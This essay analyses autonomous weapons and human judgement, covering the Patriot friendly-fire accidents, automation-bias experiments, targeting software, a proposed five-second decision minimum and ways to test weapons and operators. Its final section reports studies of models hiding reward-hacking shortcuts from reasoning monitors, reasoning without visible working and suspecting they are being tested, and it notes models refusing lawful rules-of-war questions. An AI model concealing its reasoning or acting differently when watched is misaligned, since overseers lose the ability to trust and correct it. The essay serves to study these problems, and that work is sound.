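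A weapon that can question its rules may discard the wrong ones. Software that could conclude that the ban on attacking hospitals was outdated would come closer to passing the test than software that could not, but no sensible commander would want to use it. Arkin's team put the laws of war behind a two-key lock, presumably to prevent such changes. One compromise would be to let a weapon question its permission to attack but never a prohibition, so that its own reasoning could only add grounds for holding fire. It would still sometimes hold fire for bad reasons, which could endanger a ship it was defending.

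On the less demanding view, a machine deliberates if doubt and context change its action in the right way, whether or not it understands anything or could reject its own rules. Which weapons qualify depends on which doubts and contexts count. A very lenient version would include even Phalanx, because it ignores an aircraft that could no longer hit the ship. The governor does better, because a hospital, a funeral or a lack of certainty can each stop an attack, but it can't respond to a relevant fact that nobody wrote as a statement. A stricter version would require a weapon to respond correctly to reasons its designers had not listed. It would also require the weapon to fire when it should, since a weapon that never fired would pass every test of restraint. In simulation, the best language models of early 2026 met part of that standard but fell well short when information was missing.

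Mathematics also limits what any fixed procedure can do. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a robot guarding an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot should keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. The robot can read all the code, so it has all the facts, and one choice is clearly right. But no algorithm can make the right choice for every possible program.

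The proof relies on the result that no program can always tell whether any given program will eventually finish. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "finishes" and finishing if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. The same obstacle applies to deciding whether the switch software will ever reach its harmful instruction.

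Englert and colleagues call their case artificial and do not claim that a human guard would do better. Their result refutes the claim that a machine could always find the right answer. It does little to weaken Arkin's argument, because he promised only that machines would do better than soldiers, and because a weapon deciding whether to fire on a truck does not have to judge every possible computer program.

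The two views lead to different conclusions in a case like the missile boat that has picked up survivors from a sinking ferry. Suppose nobody anticipated this when writing the drone's orders, and a language model on board holds fire because the survivors have changed the balance between the military gain and the civilian harm. On the less demanding view, the drone has deliberated, provided that it would have attacked without the survivors there. On the more demanding view, we would also need to know whether it could have questioned the orders themselves. The strict version of the less demanding test seems better for finding out whether anything in a weapon weighs an attack, because engineers can stage the ferry case, vary it and see what the drone does. It does not answer Lieblich's objection about what an attacker owes to the people on the boat, which applies even when the drone makes the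 right choice.

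## How much time combat allows and how much time human judgement needs

A person can judge an attack only if there is time to understand what the weapon has found and to act on any doubts. If combat usually allows that much time, armies have little excuse for giving up human judgement at each attack. If it seldom does, people have to make their judgements before launch or leave some of them to the machine. Defenders of fast weapons usually use the example of an incoming missile, while critics use that of a drone above a town, and both can be right about their own example.

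### The case for speed

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds. At 850 metres a second, two and a half times the speed of sound, it arrives in about 24 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the computer takes five seconds to establish a track, and the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second and must hit the missile at least two kilometres from the ship. Suppose also that the crew needs three seconds to see whether a first shot has missed before firing a second.

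| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Time to decide, with one shot | 52 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time to decide, leaving room for a second shot | 42 seconds | none |
| Time per missile if eight arrive together, with one operator and one shot at each | 6.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

An operator facing the slower missile has time to ask a few questions, but a crew facing the faster one would have to fire before the computer had finished working out its track if they wanted a second chance to hit it.

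In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement closely, although he is otherwise pessimistic about automation. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot and other air defence systems. Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at ARI, gives a more extreme example in her essay *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Systems such as Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets, work in milliseconds, so no set of controls could let a person decide on each shot.

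Someone deciding whether to shoot down an incoming rocket also has little to weigh. The rocket has no crew who might surrender, and it will probably kill somebody if it isn't stopped. The main doubt is whether the object is a rocket.

The second argument for speed concerns lost communications, and ARI considers it the strongest military case for autonomy. A drone that needs an operator's permission becomes useless when a jammer cuts its link. But the time allowed for a reply hardly matters here, because if the link is down for ten minutes, an operator given five minutes can't answer any more than one given five seconds. As with recall, the jamming also prevents the operator from stopping a mistake.

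Finally, Viteznik warns that a long delay would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed. This is a serious worry when two drones or tanks are already within range of each other, but a much weaker reason to hurry the approval of targets that staff have found on satellite images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats press reports that software in the war with Iran gave American commanders information in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. If the whole process now takes ten minutes, a five-second delay would lengthen it by less than 1 per cent.

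Waiting briefly before firing at a parked missile launcher can carry little risk that it will escape. If launchers of this type stay where they are for another 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to drive off at any moment, a one-minute wait lets about 3 per cent of them escape, and a five-second wait about 0.3 per cent. In that minute, an operator could look at the launcher from another angle or check whether the building next to it is a school. Waiting is more dangerous if the launcher is already raising its missile, because the people the missile is aimed at may die as a result.

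Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whom ARI quotes, argues that many weapons could keep a person in charge without losing much time, because the person only has to authorise the target, not steer anything. That is true of the launcher, but a person can authorise a target quickly and still misjudge it, as two accidents in Iraq showed.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot air defence system has two modes. The semi-automatic mode gives the operator approval control, and the automatic mode gives only a veto.

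One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders might accept a high risk of hitting the wrong object in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly among hostile ones. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its instructions after crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and were impressed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on the accidents, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but crews did not learn this in training.

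In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and it shot the Tornado down.

The common claim that the crew had ten seconds is uncertain. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, says that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and cites a 2003 Army document. ARI says that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and cites *Patriot Wars*, which contains no such figure. The time to impact includes the interceptor's flight, so if ARI's version is right, the operator had much less than ten seconds to think.

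After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look". They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own radar seeker found an American F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

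The standby rule had created a pause and required a human act before any shot, so formally this was close to approval control. But the director performed that act without meaning to approve anything. Hawley thinks he either did not know that the batteries would fire automatically or forgot it in the rush. A longer window might have given him a chance to remember, but only if he had known in the first place.

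An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The two accidents killed three airmen. According to the 2007 report, they were two of the 11 times that American Patriot units fired in that phase of the war. The other nine shots successfully engaged ballistic missiles, the kind of target for which fast automatic fire makes most sense, so supporters of automation can also find evidence here. The friendly aircrew died because the system mistook their aircraft for missiles.

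An Army briefing that year recommended running Patriot manually. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes its instruction that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". The Air Force went further after the F-18 was shot down and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get an answer from another headquarters. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

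Hawley blames poor preparation more than lack of time. An Army general had asked him how to keep a crew alert through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and when something goes wrong they are slow to notice and slow to take over. Before the war, the crews' training had consisted largely of rote drills. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

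The time an operator needs therefore depends on what they were doing beforehand. An operator who has followed one aircraft for half an hour may need only a few seconds to judge a new warning about it, while one alerted by an alarm after hours of boredom must first work out what is going on.

Bode and Watts studied air defence, including the Patriot accidents and three cases in which crews shot down airliners. According to ARI's summary, they argue that decades of automated air defence have made it seem normal for operators to approve the machine's recommendations. They say operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know the situation around the target, and be able to question the machine's output. More time helps operators assess the situation and question the output, but it does much less to give them an understanding of the system, which the tactical director seems to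 have lacked.

The Army changed some of its training, so crews now practise cases like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on people and automated advice

Accidents show what can go wrong, but not how often people catch the machine's mistakes. Experiments can measure that, although most participants are students and their errors don't kill anyone.

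Cummings describes a 1999 laboratory study in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated instructions while watching gauges and doing a tracking task, even though the correct information was available to them. In a later flight simulator experiment, the same researchers told participants that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer such errors and performed better overall. This supports the critics who say that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves, and it suggests that the time allowed for a decision is only one of the things an army can change.

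Cummings also studied a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers would be able to redirect in flight. A strike could involve as many as 128 missiles, and having to check each one for fuel and the right warhead would overwhelm a controller. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain were happy to give that sorting to a computer but much more doubtful about letting it recommend which missile to send. The controller might know something the computer did not, for instance that intelligence staff expected a more important target to appear soon.

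Cummings and Guerlain tested whether recommendations helped by giving 64 engineering students a paper version of the display. One version showed only the data, and another also highlighted suggested solutions. The students had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz beforehand. The test measured the speed and correctness of their choices. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could encourage automation bias, and they kept automation of the redirection decision to a minimum. Sharkey's case against approval control relies on a broadly similar experiment.

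Another Tomahawk experiment, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, tested time pressure directly. Participants matched missiles to missions before a strike. In the easy condition, they had five minutes. In the hard condition, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to redo the plan. Participants could press a button on the screen for an automatic plan that broke no rules but was usually not the best.

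The 16 people whose results counted were more likely to press the button under pressure. The odds roughly doubled, although with so few people the true increase could have been from 16 per cent to more than threefold. The quality of their plans did not change significantly, so relying on a computer when time is short can be a sensible way to cope. The person with the best plan in the hard condition had decided the computer's plan was good enough to start from. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the button but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

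Planning a strike is quite different from identifying a target. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a task closer to target identification, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed teammate gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing, and either right or wrong.

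A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, but further knowledge makes them less so. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

Participants also changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. Those rounds gave them three fewer seconds and hid more of the aircraft. The researchers report the two changes together, so the experiment can't show the effect of the lost time alone.

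In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

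The cadets failed to follow correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44 per cent of their trials in this comparison against 45 per cent of the public's. Kahn and colleagues note that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. But rejecting a correct warning can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew fired on the Iranian airliner after rejecting what they describe as a correct identification by the Aegis system. Cummings blames the ship's display, which didn't show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out during combat.

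The cadets' result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that their training caused the difference. The public respondents took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were common, and many of them lived outside the United States. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Even so, the experiment suggests that people can sometimes correct a machine in ten seconds. The cadets usually did so when they had practised the task, knew which three features to look for and could see them. They did not have to decide whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive or whether a man with a rifle was surrendering. Ten seconds may be far too little for those decisions, even if it is plenty for comparing a wing with a picture.

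### Approving targets from a list

Some of the most serious claims about hurried approval concern software that lists targets. The person approving its suggestions faces the same temptation to accept them, even though the software does not fire anything.

In Gaza, Israeli forces have used a system called Lavender to search large databases for suspected combatants. In April 2024, Israeli and Palestinian journalists published anonymous accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who had used it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that such systems only help analysts, who must check for themselves that each target is lawful.

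At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. Twenty seconds is long enough to notice a wrong name, but hardly long enough to find out why the software connected a person with an armed group. The testimony shows how at least one officer says he or she worked, but it can't establish how long other officers took or whether somebody else had already examined the same targets. The military's denial is also limited, because a rule that analysts must check each target doesn't show how carefully they did so. Records of when each recommendation appeared, what the analyst opened and when the analyst approved it would largely settle the matter, but nobody has published them.

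Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They suggest, based on later *Washington Post* reporting, that the outcomes reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before allowing a strike. If so, giving each officer five minutes would have changed less than critics suppose, because an officer could study a file carefully and still approve a weak case that the rules allowed. Both explanations could be true, since a lower standard of certainty puts more names on the list and leaves less time for each.

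The evidence from the war with Iran is mostly about speed. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help staff find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person unit using Maven had matched, before the war with Iran, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

The official claim of 2,000 targets in 96 hours works out at one every 173 seconds. A single officer approving every strike around the clock would have had less than three minutes for each. But if ten analysts were always on duty and divided the targets among them, they could have spent nearly half an hour on each one. Staff may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began. The total therefore doesn't show that anyone rushed, but it does mean that the number of people checking targets matters as much as the speed of the software.

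ARI reports that targeting errors were documented during the campaign, and that it is still unclear whether analysts were able to assess the software's recommendations. In March 2026, senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, about civilian casualties. Hurried approval is only one possible cause of an error in a fast campaign. The software may have misread an image, an analyst may have relied on old information, or a commander may have knowingly accepted the risk.

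### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses deadly force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The exemptions address much of the argument for speed, because Trophy could still destroy a rocket in milliseconds and systems that shoot down artillery shells could still intercept them within seconds of detection. The rule would mostly affect attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft where a delay of a few seconds would do little harm. Military services and commanders could also require longer waits, for instance where many civilians live nearby.

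The evidence for five seconds is much weaker than the case for having some minimum. ARI relies mainly on a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving, in which Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them. According to ARI's summary, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, their understanding keeps improving considerably up to about seven seconds, and extra time helps less after that. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

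A driver who looks up from a phone needs to know where the other cars are. For an operator deciding whether to attack a truck, knowing its location is at best a start. The operator also has to judge whether the truck is military, who is near it and whether destroying it is worth the expected harm. ARI's shorter essay relies on driving research because, according to the essay, there is little research on weapons. It also describes three stages of awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. An operator still has to weigh the attack after these three stages.

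The same essay uses ten seconds as an upper limit, beyond which waiting can do real harm. This figure comes from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification worse. An operator whose map shows where friendly troops were ten seconds ago may shoot at the wrong place, but a live picture stays current while the operator spends ten seconds studying it. The finding therefore supports faster data links, but gives little reason to shorten the time operators take to decide.

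ARI's own example also suggests that five seconds is too little. Viteznik imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer who receives a software recommendation, marked 94 per cent confidence, to attack a small boat. The officer can read that number, but has no time to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent, whether the radio signal really came from the boat in the image, or whether the software had been trained on boats of that shape. With five seconds, the officer could also glance at the image, but probably could not answer even one of those questions without having investigated it beforehand.

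The tension is sharpest in ARI's treatment of the Patriot accidents. Its April paper says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between manual and automatic modes, because the operator can't take in a recommendation and override it. Yet the proposed window is only five seconds. The two could be reconciled if ARI's ten seconds ran from detection to impact, and so included time when the interceptor was already flying, since the proposal would reserve all five seconds for the decision. But that explanation fails if Cummings is right that Patriot operators had the full ten seconds to use their veto.

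ARI replies that time is "a necessary but insufficient condition" and that operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Training doesn't help a person who has no time to use it. The essay concedes that five seconds would not have fixed the problem in the Tornado case and says only that a minimum "can make a fix possible".

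This is a good defence of having a minimum, and the Patriot accidents support the point about training, but it does not justify setting the minimum at five seconds. ARI's own account of Patriot implies that five seconds is often not enough. The driving study could at most show that less than three seconds is hopeless, not that five is adequate for judging an attack. The experiments on targeting do not show this either, because none of them varied only the number of seconds and measured how often people caught a dangerous mistake.

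ARI's better argument is that the rule would make asking for human approval the norm, and a commander who wanted a weapon to act alone would have to justify an exemption or waiver. That could be useful even if nobody knows the right number of seconds.

But the effect would depend heavily on the law's wording. In the essay, five seconds must "elapse" between the machine's recommendation and the attack. If the law required only this, a weapon could wait five seconds with nobody watching and then fire. A law that required a person's approval would prevent that, but someone could still approve the attack after half a second and wait out the rest. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name in Gaza would have taken four times the proposed minimum.

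## Testing whether a weapon or its operator weighs a decision

A military can test a weapon it owns by staging the same scene repeatedly, changing one thing and seeing whether the decision changes. It can learn far more this way than by measuring how long the weapon waits before an attack.

### What response times can show

A short response time can rule out human judgement. People need about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. If a weapon fires 50 milliseconds after detecting a truck, nobody judged that truck in between. If an operator approves an attack 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, the approval can't be based on much study of the picture. But the operator may have watched the road for the previous ten minutes and had good reasons to approve, so testers need to know when each piece of information reached the screen.

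A long response time does not prove that a weapon weighed its decision. Li and colleagues, who tested language models on 136 military scenarios, also timed the three smallest models on a gaming laptop. Those models spent an average of 27 to 31 seconds computing each decision, yet when a legal limit applied, they complied with it only 31 to 38.5 per cent of the time.

The pattern of decision times is somewhat more informative, because someone who weighs evidence should usually take longer over hard cases than easy ones. If an operator spends four seconds each on a tank in an open field and a half-hidden truck beside a clinic, a supervisor has reason to worry. But a longer time on the truck wouldn't prove much, since a confused operator may hesitate and then press the button anyway.

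### Changing one fact

A better test uses matched scenes, which are identical except for one fact. For a drone that attacks military trucks, it could work like this:

1. Testers build a scene in which an attack would be lawful, such as soldiers driving a military truck along an empty road.
2. They make a copy with one change that matters legally. The truck has stopped, say, and the soldiers are standing beside it with a raised white flag.
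3. They make another copy with a change that looks similar but has no legal importance, such as a white tarpaulin flapping over the truck.
4. They repeat all this in different light, from different distances and in random order.
5. They count how often the drone fires in each version.

Suppose three drones each face 100 scenes of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Fires at truck alone | Fires despite white flag | Fires despite white tarpaulin |
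|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Drone B | 94 | 12 | 15 |
| Drone C | 93 | 11 | 88 |

The flag does not change whether Drone A fires. Drone B holds fire when it detects the flag, but the tarpaulin test shows that it does the same for almost any white cloth. Only Drone C responds to something like surrender, and it would still attack 11 in 100 surrendering crews.

Even Drone C may be following a rule about white flags that an engineer wrote in advance. To find out, testers could use signs of surrender that the designers did not list, such as soldiers laying their rifles on the road and walking away. The testers would have to keep these scenes secret from the manufacturer, which could otherwise train the software on them.

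Tests that place a child beside the truck need a different scoring method, because the rule on proportionality does not forbid every attack that endangers civilians. The right response might be to wait or to use a smaller weapon. Testers could vary both the number of civilians and the importance of the target. If the drone stops attacking at three civilians whether the truck carries blankets or a missile about to be launched at a city, it is counting civilians without weighing them against the target's importance. A drone that looks up both values in a table would pass this test, so passing would not show that the table is any good.

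Testers can also change details that should not affect a decision and check whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues found that the three commercial models in their test all refused to answer scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence and humanitarian dilemmas were similar. Changing only the setting could have changed the answer.

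### Counting how often it holds fire

Some scenes should leave a careful observer unsure. To find them, testers could show pictures to 20 experienced officers and military lawyers and label as ambiguous any that split the group. They could then compare how often the weapon fires at clear military targets, ambiguous objects and clear civilian ones.

The test must include clear cases as well as ambiguous ones. If a drone holds fire on 60 per cent of both ambiguous scenes and plain military targets, it may be unreliable rather than cautious. A drone that responds to doubt should fire less often as scenes become more ambiguous. It also helps to record whether the drone, after holding fire, moves to get a new view or only analyses the same image again.

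With language models, testers also have to separate caution from refusal. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. Johns and colleagues gave models an exam on the rules of war and found that some declined questions with a clear and lawful answer, apparently because phrases such as "hostile intent" set off their safety filters. A filter that reacts to a phrase will block a harmless question and let through a dangerous one worded differently, so testers who counted its refusals as restraint would overrate the model.

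### Changing only the time

If operators weigh the decision during the pause before an attack, a longer pause should sometimes lead to better decisions. Testers could give operators the same mixture of sound and faulty recommendations with 5, 10, 30 or 60 seconds to respond, in random order. The published experiments on targeting did not isolate the effect of response time in this way.

A useful extra condition would blank the screen after five seconds but prevent the operator from answering until thirty have passed. If the extra time helps equally with the blank screen and the live picture, the benefit came from thinking about what the operators had already seen. If it helps only with the live picture, they needed more information. If it helps with neither, a longer decision window would achieve little unless something else, such as training, also changed.

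The same experiment works on software if only the time changes. Li and colleagues made their small models faster by storing the models' internal numbers less precisely, a common way of fitting a model onto modest hardware. At the lowest precision, decisions took 17 to 20 seconds and legal compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. The compression had damaged the models themselves, so this drop does not show that haste makes models less lawful. Most of their decisions also still took longer than the five seconds Li and colleagues used as a tactical limit.

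The same study's comparison of models with and without written reasoning is easier to interpret. Because reasoning improved compliance, Li and colleagues suggest that a short instruction to list three legal limits before recommending an action could help similarly, with little overhead. They may be right, but the comparison used the models' built-in reasoning modes, so it doesn't show that a short list would work as well.

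### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to test operators is to plant mistakes. Airport security does something similar, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A military could insert recommendations it knows to be wrong, such as an ambulance labelled as a missile launcher, and count how many the operator rejects.

The number of wrong recommendations an operator rejects means little without the operator's record on correct ones. Suppose two operators each see 50 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones. The first rejects 45 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones, while the second rejects 40 and 3. The first catches more mistakes, but mostly by rejecting nearly everything, and the second is much better at telling right from wrong recommendations. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies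 related to autonomous weapons, describes both automation bias and the opposite failing, in which people distrust a machine so much that they constantly monitor or override it.

Several details determine whether the test is fair:

- The operator must be able to detect the error from the information on the screen. If the ambulance's markings are out of view, the test measures luck.
- The errors should be rare. People tend to miss things more often when they seldom occur, so an operator who catches eight in ten during a drill full of mistakes may do much worse on a quiet night.
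- The errors should resemble the software's real ones. Ambulances are easy if the software's usual mistake is to confuse two kinds of truck.
- Operators should not know which recommendations are planted, and the system must make it physically impossible to fire on them.

An operator who knows that some alerts during service are false may hesitate over a real missile because it could be a test. The navy should therefore plant errors only in a simulator for a ship's crew that has ten seconds to react. A drone unit that approves targets over several minutes could receive planted errors during ordinary work, as long as somebody reveals each one straight after the operator decides.

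Planted errors could also show whether a new display helps. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards that explain part of the software's process make the operator's job more complicated and can weaken human control. A military could test operators on the same planted errors with and without the explanations. If operators accept more wrong recommendations when given a convincing explanation, the dashboard is making things worse. Puscas also points out that software that continues to learn requires new kinds of operator training. Old test results would become unreliable too, because the software's mistakes may change as it learns.

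A military should test the operator and the software together as well as separately. Suppose the software wrongly recommends attacking 2 of every 100 civilian trucks, and operators catch 80 per cent of planted errors. If the two kinds of failure were independent, operators would approve attacks on only 0.4 trucks in 100. But a dark or blurred picture that causes the software to make a mistake is likely to mislead the operator too. If operators catch only 30 per cent of the software's actual mistakes, they will approve attacks on 1.4 trucks in 100.

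### Separating sight from reasoning

When a drone fires on a surrendering crew, it may have failed to detect the white flag, or it may have detected it and attacked anyway. A better camera might fix the first problem but not the second. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) tried to distinguish such failures in models small enough to run on a laptop.

Three engineers at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6. They tested four models that can process pictures and text, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. The models first had to recognise trucks and construction machines that another program had mistaken for tanks, tell working vehicles from wrecks, and tell tanks from lighter armoured vehicles.

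The results on wrecks show why testers need both halves of each matched pair, the destroyed vehicle and the working one. The larger Gemma model correctly identified all 20 destroyed vehicles, but it also called 12 of the 20 working vehicles destroyed. A test with only wrecks would have missed those errors and made it look as if the model would never waste an attack on a destroyed vehicle.

Barkley and colleagues then built five scenarios, each with a working tank, a truck and a wreck. A model described each picture, and a fresh copy of the same model read the descriptions and chose where to send a single drone. When they repeated the test, every model chose from descriptions written by the larger Qwen model, which had proved good at interpreting images.

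| Model | Right choice using its own descriptions | Right choice using the better descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Larger Qwen | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Smaller Gemma | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger Gemma | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The larger Gemma model chose correctly in one of five scenarios on its own and in all five when given accurate descriptions, so its main problem was probably perception. Random guessing would get all five right only about once in 240 attempts. The smaller Gemma model chose badly even with accurate descriptions, which Barkley and colleagues call a collapse of reasoning. Five scenarios are very few to support that conclusion, since random guessing among three objects would get all five wrong about 13 per cent of the time.

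The method is more valuable than the scores. The working tank was objective A in every scenario, so a model that always chose the first object would have scored 100 per cent. The instructions also described a working tank as the greatest threat and trucks and wrecks as less important, which nearly gave the answer away.

More importantly, the instructions declared every object hostile and gave no option to hold fire, so the models could weigh one attack against another but not whether to attack at all. Researchers could add that option and a crew surrendering under a white flag, then present the scene once as a picture and once as an accurate written description. If a model holds fire only when it reads the description, the problem is in how it interprets the picture. Attacking even after reading about the flag would be a more serious problem for its operators, because a misread picture couldn't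 explain it.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a decision was reached

The smaller Gemma model explained one of its bad choices by describing an overturned American tank that appeared nowhere in the reports. This imagined tank may not be why the model attacked the wrong target, because the required format put the choice before the explanation. Language models produce text in order, so the explanation came too late to affect the choice unless the model had worked something out beforehand. GPT-4o scored these explanations out of ten, but a high score shows only that the model justified its choice well.

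Written reasoning that comes before an answer can affect that answer, so it is more promising as evidence, but it can still leave out what mattered. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

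*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's report. According to the report, words about shortcuts also became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 per cent. The penalty had therefore mostly taught the model to stop writing about the shortcuts. In a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

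This result suggests a risk in training a weapon's model to write legally respectable reasoning. If trainers penalise reasoning such as "there is a bus nearby, but the target is worth it", the model may learn to stop mentioning the bus and attack anyway. More encouragingly, the tested model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts would not have shown that the model took none.

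The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published further evidence in December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI estimated that the hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way. A model that can do this could also weigh an attack without leaving a written trace, or decide first and write the reasons afterwards.

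Recent models were better than older ones at leaving certain things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

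Tests may also become less informative. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model behave better, but it makes that hard to check, because only about eight in 200 test scenarios would lack the suspicion and could serve as a comparison.

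These findings all concern general-purpose models, none of which was controlling a weapon. They would matter for a drone that carried a language model, or for a headquarters that used one to recommend targets, but not for software that only scores pictures of trucks, which cannot detect that it is being tested. The problem is worse with human operators, who almost always know when they are in an exercise. One way around this is to plant errors in their ordinary work.

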